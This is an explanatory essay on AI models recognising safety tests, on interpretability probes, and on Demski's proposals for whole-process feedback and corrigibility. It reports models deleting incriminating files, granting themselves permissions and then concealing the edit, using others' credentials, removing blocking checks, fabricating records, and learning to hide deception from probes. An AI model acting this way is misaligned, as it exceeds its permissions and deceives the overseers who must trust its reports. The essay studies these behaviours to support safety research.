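The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant has been sharing its company's private techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan may expose this and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete anything. With the testing direction suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

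| Test | Normal model voiced suspicion | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, suspicion suppressed | Older model, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppression makes model B less likely to treat a test as a test, so the test could expose the model. The judge still looks only at the model's actions, but the researchers need access to its computation to set up the test.

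When the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, they saw no misaligned actions, so the effect is probably not just due to damage to the model. But the figure of 8 to 9 percent is less reliable than it looks, because it is the highest result from several directions, most of which gave between 0 and 5 percent, and the researchers had adjusted the strength to make effects easy to see. Suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without first discussing the deletion, which Anthropic considers unusual.

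Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test when it refused to delete the files. Suppressing the testing direction still changed its behaviour, which suggests that unspoken suspicion of a test may have contributed to the refusal. Someone who read only the model's text would have had no reason to doubt the refusal.

Another scenario put Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. The unmodified model called the scenario a test and declined to play the role. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept prioritising production even after learning that a clinic had 47 patients with acute poisoning. The original refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the model would run a real mine.

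Suspicion does not explain all of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. In every experiment that suppressed this suspicion, the released model did at least about as well as Anthropic's previous models. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version from the same training run, which then sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that training improved the model in ways that do not depend on recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved in tests it could not have distinguished from ordinary use.

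### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on its 2026 models and mostly found modest effects. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. It had little effect on other tests. Another Mowshowitz post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from Anthropic's card. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest, or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also do so with a real criminal.

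According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model showed a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with its suspicion suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally.

Models have become better at recognising tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

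Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

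cheema objects that these figures do not show how awareness changed the choices, or by how much. If suspicion made the model more honest in 43 percent of the audits, they overstate its honesty. If it made the model treat the scene as a game and behave recklessly, they understate it.

The motive is also uncertain. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared features related to scheming with features related to sycophancy in a small open model, GPT-OSS-20b. Strengthening either kind raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Recognizing a test would help a model please its observers as much as it would help it hide something from them.

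### Telling the model that it is or isn't a test

A tester without access to a model's activations can try to change its beliefs by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time without the line and 7 percent with it. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers one environment.

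This is object-level feedback, and it exposed behaviour that depended on being tested. But it worked because Fable 5.2 still cheated in that honeypot without the extra line. In most of peralice's other honeypots, its cheating rate was already close to zero, so the line could not have lowered it much, whatever the reason for the good behaviour. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading.

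If a model already suspects a test, the tester has to persuade it that there is none. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation, without saying that it suspects one. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and worked better than changing the model's activations. Stating that the model was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

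That result is encouraging for testers who can change only the prompt. It also means that Anthropic's suppression experiments could underestimate the effect of awareness, if they left some awareness in place. However, a model that has learned that testers lie may ignore their assurances in the prompt.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

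Success depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed "respecting warnings" succeeded in 61.3 percent of those attempts. The rate was only 22.8 percent when they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. This mistake gives a model a reason to ignore a warning, since the warning may look like the attacker's text. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

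So a developer cannot correct a score by assuming the model behaved better during the test than it otherwise would. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

### Using what interpretability finds

Developers can turn a finding about a model's internal activity into feedback by using it as a check before release or by adding it to the reward during training.

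Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a check of the first kind. An early version of Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it should not have been able to make. It then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. The researchers saw activity in features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment", and a tool that turns activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for the action. Anthropic reported that such cover-ups were extremely rare, and the final version appeared to behave better.

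Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) explain how the tool works. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

activation → description → reconstructed activation

The first model therefore has to put information about the activation into words. But the reward depends on the reconstruction, not on whether a person would be right to believe the description, so an overseer still needs other evidence. In the Mythos case, the features and the description agreed.

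As with a chain of thought, a developer can act on such a finding without putting it into the reward, for example by delaying the release or fixing the training environment that encouraged the behaviour.

Putting the finding into the reward is faster. A probe reads the activations and estimates how likely it is that the model is being deceptive, say, and training lowers the reward accordingly:

reward = task score − λ × probe's estimate

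The model can raise this reward by being honest or by representing deception in a part of the layer the probe does not measure. As a greatly simplified example, suppose a layer has only two numbers and the probe reads the first. Before training, deception appears as (3, 0), so the probe reads 3. If training moves it to (0, 3), the probe reads 0, but later layers can still use the second number. The outputs would be the same, but the probe would no longer detect deception. Grading a chain of thought carries the same risk.

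Experiments have gone both ways:

- Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained coding models against probes for deception. This often taught the models to conceal deception, through changes in their behaviour or their activations, unless the researchers constrained the training in particular ways.
- Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project, found a probe that could identify correct answers to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly in a very small model. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.
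- The interpretability company Goodfire had more success. In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, rewards from probes reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. This is the developer's own account of its method.

Goodfire's result shows that a probe can keep working even when it is used in training, at least for hallucinations. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a deceptive model may benefit much more from evading the probe.

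Critics call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a researcher who has worked on the technique, replies that it could plausibly help with safety and that not researching it would be a mistake. One commenter distinguishes researching the technique from selling it to leading AI companies, and wants interpretability to remain a test that nobody trains on. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training on one signal can be a reasonable tradeoff if other reliable ways to check the model remain, but that a developer who trains on all of them has none left.

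Penalising evaluation awareness in particular would target the wrong thing, because recognising a test is harmless in itself. The model could stop representing tests in the way a probe detects and still behave differently in them, and the developer could no longer rely on the suppression experiment to find out. Developers want the model to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. To reward it, a developer would have to compare the model's behaviour in both conditions, which requires a test that the model does not recognise.

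### More realistic tests and real use

Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026). The company does not rely on realism alone, because its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

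OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests more like real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a different model continue from the same point. If that model uses a tool, another language model generates the tool's response from a snapshot of the files and the original record. An inconsistency in that response can reveal that the situation is artificial, and each generation of models is better at detecting such signs.

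Tests can therefore become less useful over time. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three older scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's responses to all three had often included statements that it recognised the scenario, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to show what it would do in a real case.

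Realistic tests still help. After OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks, it wrote new tests based on the model's actual failures. In July 2026, it reported that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is direct evidence that better object-level feedback can fix some faults, even in models that know about testing.

Real use is the most realistic test, but it offers few examples of rare failures. If a model did something dangerous once in a million conversations, a monitor that caught every case would need to check about three million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of detecting one. A monitor that missed half the cases would need to check about six million. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from seeing what the model would have done next.

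OpenAI tries to catch rare failures sooner by giving auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data. They can try far more situations than a person could, but a model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave well for that reason.

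Object-level feedback can catch model B if its faults appear in ordinary work, where people can observe enough of them and survive the consequences. Developers cannot rely on it for a fault that appears only when a model believes it has a real chance to do serious harm, because the model may recognise a staged chance as fake. They could at least use interpretability to find which of their 100 tests the model failed to recognise as tests, and count only the passes on those.

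## A learner that accepts feedback on its own reasoning

A MONA overseer approves each action but not the computation inside a step, and a probe reads only some of a network's activity. Demski wants people to be able to criticise every adaptive part of a learner, including the part that takes in their criticism. He calls this whole-process feedback. The proposals for such a learner are theoretical, and he has found serious faults in his own.

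### Deleting hypotheses one at a time

The simplest way to give feedback on a hypothesis is to delete it. Demski considers this in Solomonoff induction, a theoretical learner whose hypotheses are computer programs that predict its observations. Some programs begin with the same code, called a prefix. A prefix can change the programming language for the rest of the program, so programs that share one may have a lot in common. If one of them is malign, meaning that it predicts well while pursuing an aim of its own, there is reason to suspect the others.

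Suppose programs a and b share a prefix, while c and d begin differently. A person finds that a is malign and deletes it. The remaining weights add up to 0.8, so the learner divides each by 0.8 to make them add up to 1.

| Program | Weight before | Weight after deleting a | Weight if the learner also halved b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.43 |
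| d | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.43 |

Program b has become more credible because the program most similar to it turned out to be malign. The last column shows roughly what a person would want instead, but Solomonoff induction has no rule that produces it. If 20 more bits can follow a prefix, about a million programs share that prefix, and a person would have to find and delete every malign one.

The learner does much better with ordinary observations. If a and b both predict rain and the day is dry, both lose weight. There is also a guarantee about its predictions. Measured in bits, its total loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most

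log₂(1/w)

where w is that hypothesis's initial weight. Starting with a weight of one in a million on the best hypothesis therefore costs the learner at most about 20 bits, however long it runs. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski points out that no such guarantee covers feedback about the hypotheses themselves.

### A judge above the judge

Designers could add a second level of hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are malign. People would label some examples, and the second level would learn the pattern and apply it to program b without being prompted.

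But the labels show only whether the second level's verdicts are right, so they are object-level feedback on the second level. Suppose people reject 50 hypotheses that locate the cleaning robot's reward in its button, and all 50 refer to the button explicitly in their code. One second-level hypothesis might reject any program that locates reward in the button, while another might reject only programs that do so explicitly. Both fit every label, but the second would accept a program that locates reward in the button without mentioning it explicitly.

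Demski sees no reason to expect fewer malign hypotheses on the second level than on the first. Adding a third level to evaluate the second would leave the third unevaluated. So he wants feedback to apply to the whole process, with hypotheses that evaluate each other and themselves instead of a separate level that evaluates them.

It is unclear how such a learner should update. Suppose hypothesis A counts against B, and B counts against C. An observation that makes A less credible then makes B more credible, which in turn makes C less credible, even though the observation had nothing to do with B or C. A hypothesis can also support itself, so that its weight depends partly on its own weight.

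One reader suggested a simpler design with a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges them and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The reader thought the main dangers were the cost and the chance that the system would remove its own ability to improve. Demski agreed that meeting this one requirement might not take years. He expected the difficulty to be in combining it with his other requirements, such as learning when any piece of feedback might be wrong. Better interpretability tools would not remove the difficulty, because he was asking how a system should learn from criticism even if people could read everything inside it.

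### Choosing from the top tenth

Demski's first attempt at such a system, in *Learning Normativity*, is built from quantilizers. A quantilizer is a method for choosing among plans when their scores may be wrong. Given 100 plans, an ordinary optimiser picks the highest-scoring one, while a quantilizer with a top-10-percent rule picks one of the ten highest-scoring plans at random. The plans come from what Demski calls a safe distribution, a source that rarely produces a catastrophic plan. Imitating what people do might be one way to get such a source.

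Suppose one of the 100 plans is catastrophic, but a flaw in the scoring ranks it first. The optimiser is certain to pick it, while the quantilizer has a one in ten chance of doing so. In general, if a fraction c of the plans in the safe distribution is catastrophic and the quantilizer chooses from the top fraction q, then

chance of catastrophe ≤ c / q

In the example, this is 0.01 / 0.1, or 10 percent. Picking at random from all 100 plans would reduce the risk to 1 percent, but the chosen plan would usually be mediocre.

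A quantilizer needs a value function to score plans, a safe distribution to supply them and a cutoff such as 10 percent. Designers could get any of these wrong, so Demski wants the system to learn all three. It would also use quantilization to choose them, which requires further value functions, safe distributions and cutoffs, and so on without end.

To avoid an endless stack of levels, he gives everything the same form. The system works with packages, which he calls UTAAs, for "unified type for all arguments". Each package is a program or neural network that can supply an output for the user, a value function, a safe distribution over other packages, and a cutoff. One round works like this:

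1. The system draws three packages at random from a starting distribution.
2. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the cutoff from the last.
3. It draws candidate packages from that safe distribution and ranks them with that value function.
4. It picks one at random from those above the cutoff. This is a new package.

Repeating this many times produces a new distribution of packages that the next round can draw from. The process ends when another round would leave the distribution unchanged, which Demski calls a stationary distribution. The user then draws one package from it and uses that package's output.

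A simplified example shows why reaching a stationary distribution isn't enough. Suppose every package is either sound or unsound, and a round produces a sound package whenever at least two of the three it draws are sound. If a share p of the packages is sound in one round, the share in the next is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

| Round | Starting with 60% sound | Starting with 40% sound |
|---|---|---|
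| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

Each run approaches a stationary distribution, but one run's distribution contains only sound packages and the other's contains none. People therefore have to steer the system by changing where it starts.

### Feedback on a package and its code

When a person criticises a package, the system lowers its confidence in every starting distribution that tends to produce that package. This also counts against the packages that selected the criticised one. In Solomonoff induction, by contrast, deleting program a made its sibling more credible.

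When a person criticises an output, the system updates against all packages that contain it. She can also give feedback on a value function, or on the method for choosing value functions. Because value functions can inspect other packages' source code, people can teach packages to recognise suspicious code and give it a low score. A package could then fail because its method was bad, even if its output was good.

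The system would need an enormous amount of computation, because it has to run a large tree of quantilizations many times to find out what a starting distribution leads to.

Demski found two main faults in the design. He thought the more serious one was that the system could not reinterpret feedback. When a person calls something "weird", she may mean that it is bad or only that it is unusual. The system converts her comment into an update only once, so learning more about how people speak would not change what it had already concluded.

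The other fault is that the starting distribution might be mostly malign. Malign packages could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle, deadly bugs. The malign code would then disappear, but the bugs would remain in every later round. Criticising the malign packages would have no effect, because none would be left in the stationary distribution.

Nothing selected the starting packages, so the system has no earlier judgement to correct. A person could remove malign packages from the starting distribution directly, but that would again mean deleting hypotheses one at a time. Demski's only solution was to assume that the starting distribution is already stationary, so that criticism of a package would apply wherever the package appeared in the process. But he did not know how to find such distributions without running code that might be malign.

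### A second version

Demski tried to fix both faults in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020), where he called the packages question-answering systems. People supply the starting safe distribution and a value function based on a literal reading of all their feedback. This feedback includes examples of bad code and records of systems at work, with the bad steps marked. The systems also learn from these examples how to judge each other.

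Later rounds can interpret the feedback more carefully. If someone marked an answer "weird", the first round would treat that as criticism, but a later one might take it to mean only "unusual". The first round still applies every piece of feedback literally, so it should eliminate a system that has learned to ignore people. No system judges itself, because each judge comes from a separate branch of the process.

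By the end of the post, Demski doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point. The limit on risk, c / q, applies to one round. With a top-10-percent rule, it can grow tenfold in each further round, so a risk of one in a million could become a certainty after six more. This would not happen if each round also made the system much better at recognising catastrophes. For example, if the first round carried a 1 percent risk and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2 percent. Demski could not show that the improvement would be large enough.

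Errors might also spread. In the example with sound and unsound packages, two sound packages could outvote an unsound one. Demski thought real quantilization might not correct errors this way, because a poor enough value function or safe distribution would spoil the result even if the other was good. If both must be sound and 99 percent of systems are sound at first, only 53 percent will be sound after six rounds.

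He suggested considering only systems similar to the current one, and stopping whenever the next round would not be an improvement. But similarity is hard to define safely. A system could answer all questions but one the same way as its predecessor, and in the remaining answer recommend a successor with the opposite values.

### How high can people judge?

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that people could supply the feedback it needs. The lowest level of feedback is a judgement about what an assistant told Ben, the next is about what counts as helping Ben, and the third is about how an assistant should learn what counts as helping. Shah thought that people reasoning at the higher levels often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case.

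Demski replied that his system should be able to accept feedback at any level but would not require it at every level. Shah then asked what the point of accepting feedback at, say, level six or above would be if people were basically unable to give any there.

Demski answered that the system would have to reason at those levels anyway, and could learn to do so from lower levels. A lesson about recognising manipulation applies to a plan, to the value function that scored it and to the method that chose the value function. A compact system would probably reuse the same code or neurons for all three. If people failed at level six only because they could not keep so many levels in mind, the system should estimate what they would say with better working memory.

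This depends on the lessons carrying over correctly, and the proposal was meant to explain that kind of generalisation. The argument that a compact system must share information between levels gives some reason to expect generalisation, but a mistaken lesson could spread as easily as a correct one.

Shah also thought a fixed way of interpreting feedback might be good enough. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes:

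P(choice) ∝ e^(β × value of the choice)

A larger β means fewer mistakes. Demski objected that under this rule the most common choice always looks best. If 70 of 100 people fell for a trick question, a system using the rule would conclude that people value the wrong answer more. Shah accepted that the rule would eventually fail, but thought developers could replace it as systems became more capable. He also pointed out that a network trained under a crude rule might learn a better one than its designers had written.

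This stemmed from a disagreement about how much an alignment method has to achieve. Shah did not think researchers needed one that worked at every level of capability. He preferred to notice when a method was failing, fix it and continue, perhaps by letting a system act freely only in approved situations and adding more over time. Demski worried that developers might not know how capable their system was. For example, GPT-3 could imitate many different people, so he thought it was probably smarter than any one imitation suggested.

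Demski and Shah did not settle whether early feedback could trap the system in a bad interpretation of everything that came later. Demski's ideal was to restart training from the beginning whenever people gave new feedback, so that old and new feedback would count equally in the first round. He admitted that this was impractical. Shah still suspected that the first feedback might have too much influence, and said he would need to see pseudocode for the procedure to be sure.

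A 2021 review by Jérémy Perret, with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, noted that Demski had not defined "feedback" or "process". The reviewers thought researchers needed a clearer idea of learning before adding layers of feedback to it. They agreed that a level that can accept feedback about itself would end the regress. But such a level's conclusions would depend heavily on its initial prior, and two learners of this kind might never agree about which norms to follow.

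The malign starting distribution is an extreme case of the same dependence. The reviewers did not count the lack of a solution as a failure, because Demski had published a research agenda rather than a finished method.

### An earlier version as the overseer

Evan Hubinger had already described a different way to supply process-level feedback in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), developing an idea of Paul Christiano's. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training penalises the model for what it does on them. This fails if the adversary cannot produce such an input. Hubinger credits Christiano with the example of a model that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody was known to have factored. The model could easily check the factors by multiplying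 them, but the adversary could not find them.

The relaxed version lets the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be enough. An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in use, based on the most worrying description α:

max over α of P(α comes true in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α)

If there were a 10 percent chance that the factors would appear while the model was in use, and a 50 percent chance that it would then misbehave, the estimated chance of misbehaviour would be 5 percent. Training penalises the model based on this estimate.

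The overseer cannot test the model on an input that does not exist, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from its internals. Hubinger therefore considers transparency the central problem. An overseer that starts out uncertain can reject an opaque model without understanding it. It is harder to ensure that training can find a capable model that is safe and transparent enough for the overseer to tell that it is safe.

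Hubinger's overseer is a person who can consult the model. This makes the overseer more knowledgeable, but a corrupt model would be helping to judge itself. To avoid that, the overseer could consult an earlier version that developers trust, as long as checks are frequent enough that the current model has no time to learn to deceive the earlier one. If the overseer found a problem, they could search the saved versions for the point where it began and retrain from just before then. By repeatedly halving the range, they could search 1,000 versions in about ten checks.

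Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares having such an overseer inspect the model at intervals with training the model directly on the overseer's verdicts. He thinks that once a model is deceptive, it may be able to fool whatever tools people use to inspect it, which is a reason to train on the verdicts and prevent deception from developing. But this approach is risky, because in the experiments with probes, training against a detector taught some models to conceal deception. Hubinger's method therefore needs an overseer that the model cannot fool at any point in training.

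In a comment on *Learning Normativity*, Hubinger suggested a way to get the feedback Demski wanted. The model would learn from the overseer's verdicts and also learn to imitate the overseer, so each version could help judge the next. This avoids a second level that feedback can't change, but developers still have to trust the person and the early model that start the process.

Demski replied that he wanted a general theory of how a system should learn from process-level feedback, with guarantees like those for prediction. He also objected to related methods built entirely from people consulting models, because people who noticed a systematic flaw in such a structure's reasoning would have no systematic way to correct it. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the people inside the structure could work out better ways to reason, given enough time.

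### Complete feedback

In 2024, Demski returned to the subject with a simpler requirement, which he connected to corrigibility. An AI is corrigible in this sense if it lets its creator modify its preferences. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains why researchers expected this to be unnatural. A rational agent would usually resist the change, because it would then stop working towards what it wants now.

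Demski calls his weak version of corrigibility "complete feedback", meaning that a trainer can modify the system's hypotheses in any way. He explains it using an algorithm from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016). The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. It works like a betting market in which a contract pays $1 if a statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent. The hypotheses are traders, and they gain influence when their bets make money.

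In a system with complete feedback, the trainer can add any trader to the market. Suppose an existing trader bets heavily that whatever Ben approves of is good for him, even when the assistant has manipulated him. The trainer could add a trader that works out each of these bets and makes the opposite one. If the existing trader buys 100 contracts, the new one sells 100, so their trades cancel out. The trainer could also change a trader's wealth directly. Either way, she gives feedback on a hypothesis and not just on its predictions. When a reader asked to see the mathematics, Demski acknowledged that his explanation was inadequate.

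Such a system might do now whatever it thinks its trainer will later approve. If it predicted that she was about to tell it to stand still, it would stand still immediately. She could prevent this by planning to give a more precise instruction, such as to stand still from the moment she speaks until she says otherwise.

Demski wants the system to accept all the feedback it has already been given, but to trust future feedback only if that feedback would be legitimate. Feedback it got by manipulating someone would not be legitimate. Suppose Ben's assistant predicts that he will praise it for recommending a new boiler, as long as it does not mention the cheap valve. If it has learned what legitimacy means, that prediction gives it no reason to keep quiet about the valve.

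The assistant has to learn this from people, and a manipulative hypothesis that already had enough influence could interfere by leading the assistant to manipulate the trainer into strengthening that hypothesis. Demski treats this as a separate problem, which the trainer must solve by giving feedback against such hypotheses. He therefore claims only that complete feedback is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. Without it, some bad hypotheses will always survive, such as the button hypothesis when the only feedback is reward, or the human simulator when people judge only answers.

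The claim is convincing if designers must rely on feedback to exclude those hypotheses, but weaker if they can make a system safe another way. A good prior might keep the button hypothesis from gaining influence, and decoupled approval removed nearly all the tampering in REALab without ruling that hypothesis out.

A reader raised a different concern, that a trainer's changes might conflict with the rest of the system's learning. If training continually makes a system's beliefs more accurate, and the trainer adds a trader that makes some of them less accurate, the learning process might find a way around the new trader. The reader saw no such danger when more than one prediction could be accurate. For example, a system that predicts it will stand up, and then does, is correct, but it would have been just as correct if it had predicted that it would stay seated and then done so. Feedback that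 favored one of these predictions would shape what the system does without making it wrong about anything.

Earlier in the same exchange, Demski argued that accurate prediction is not enough for safety, because a system could learn to use its predictions to influence the world. He regards beliefs as a kind of decision because they can have effects when somebody looks at them.

Demski left two technical questions open. The first is what guarantees a system with complete feedback could offer. Existing theories guarantee good predictions of what a learner observes, but this system would have to learn well from feedback about anything. Demski expects that some modification of the standard for logical induction will work. Under that standard, no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

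Another open problem is how a system should treat feedback it considers illegitimate. Suppose an assistant predicts that somebody will bribe its trainer tomorrow. If it blocks her future instructions, she cannot correct it if it was wrong about the bribe. If it must obey whatever she says tomorrow, it has a reason to influence her today. Demski does not know whether one design can remove both the incentive to block her and the incentive to influence her.
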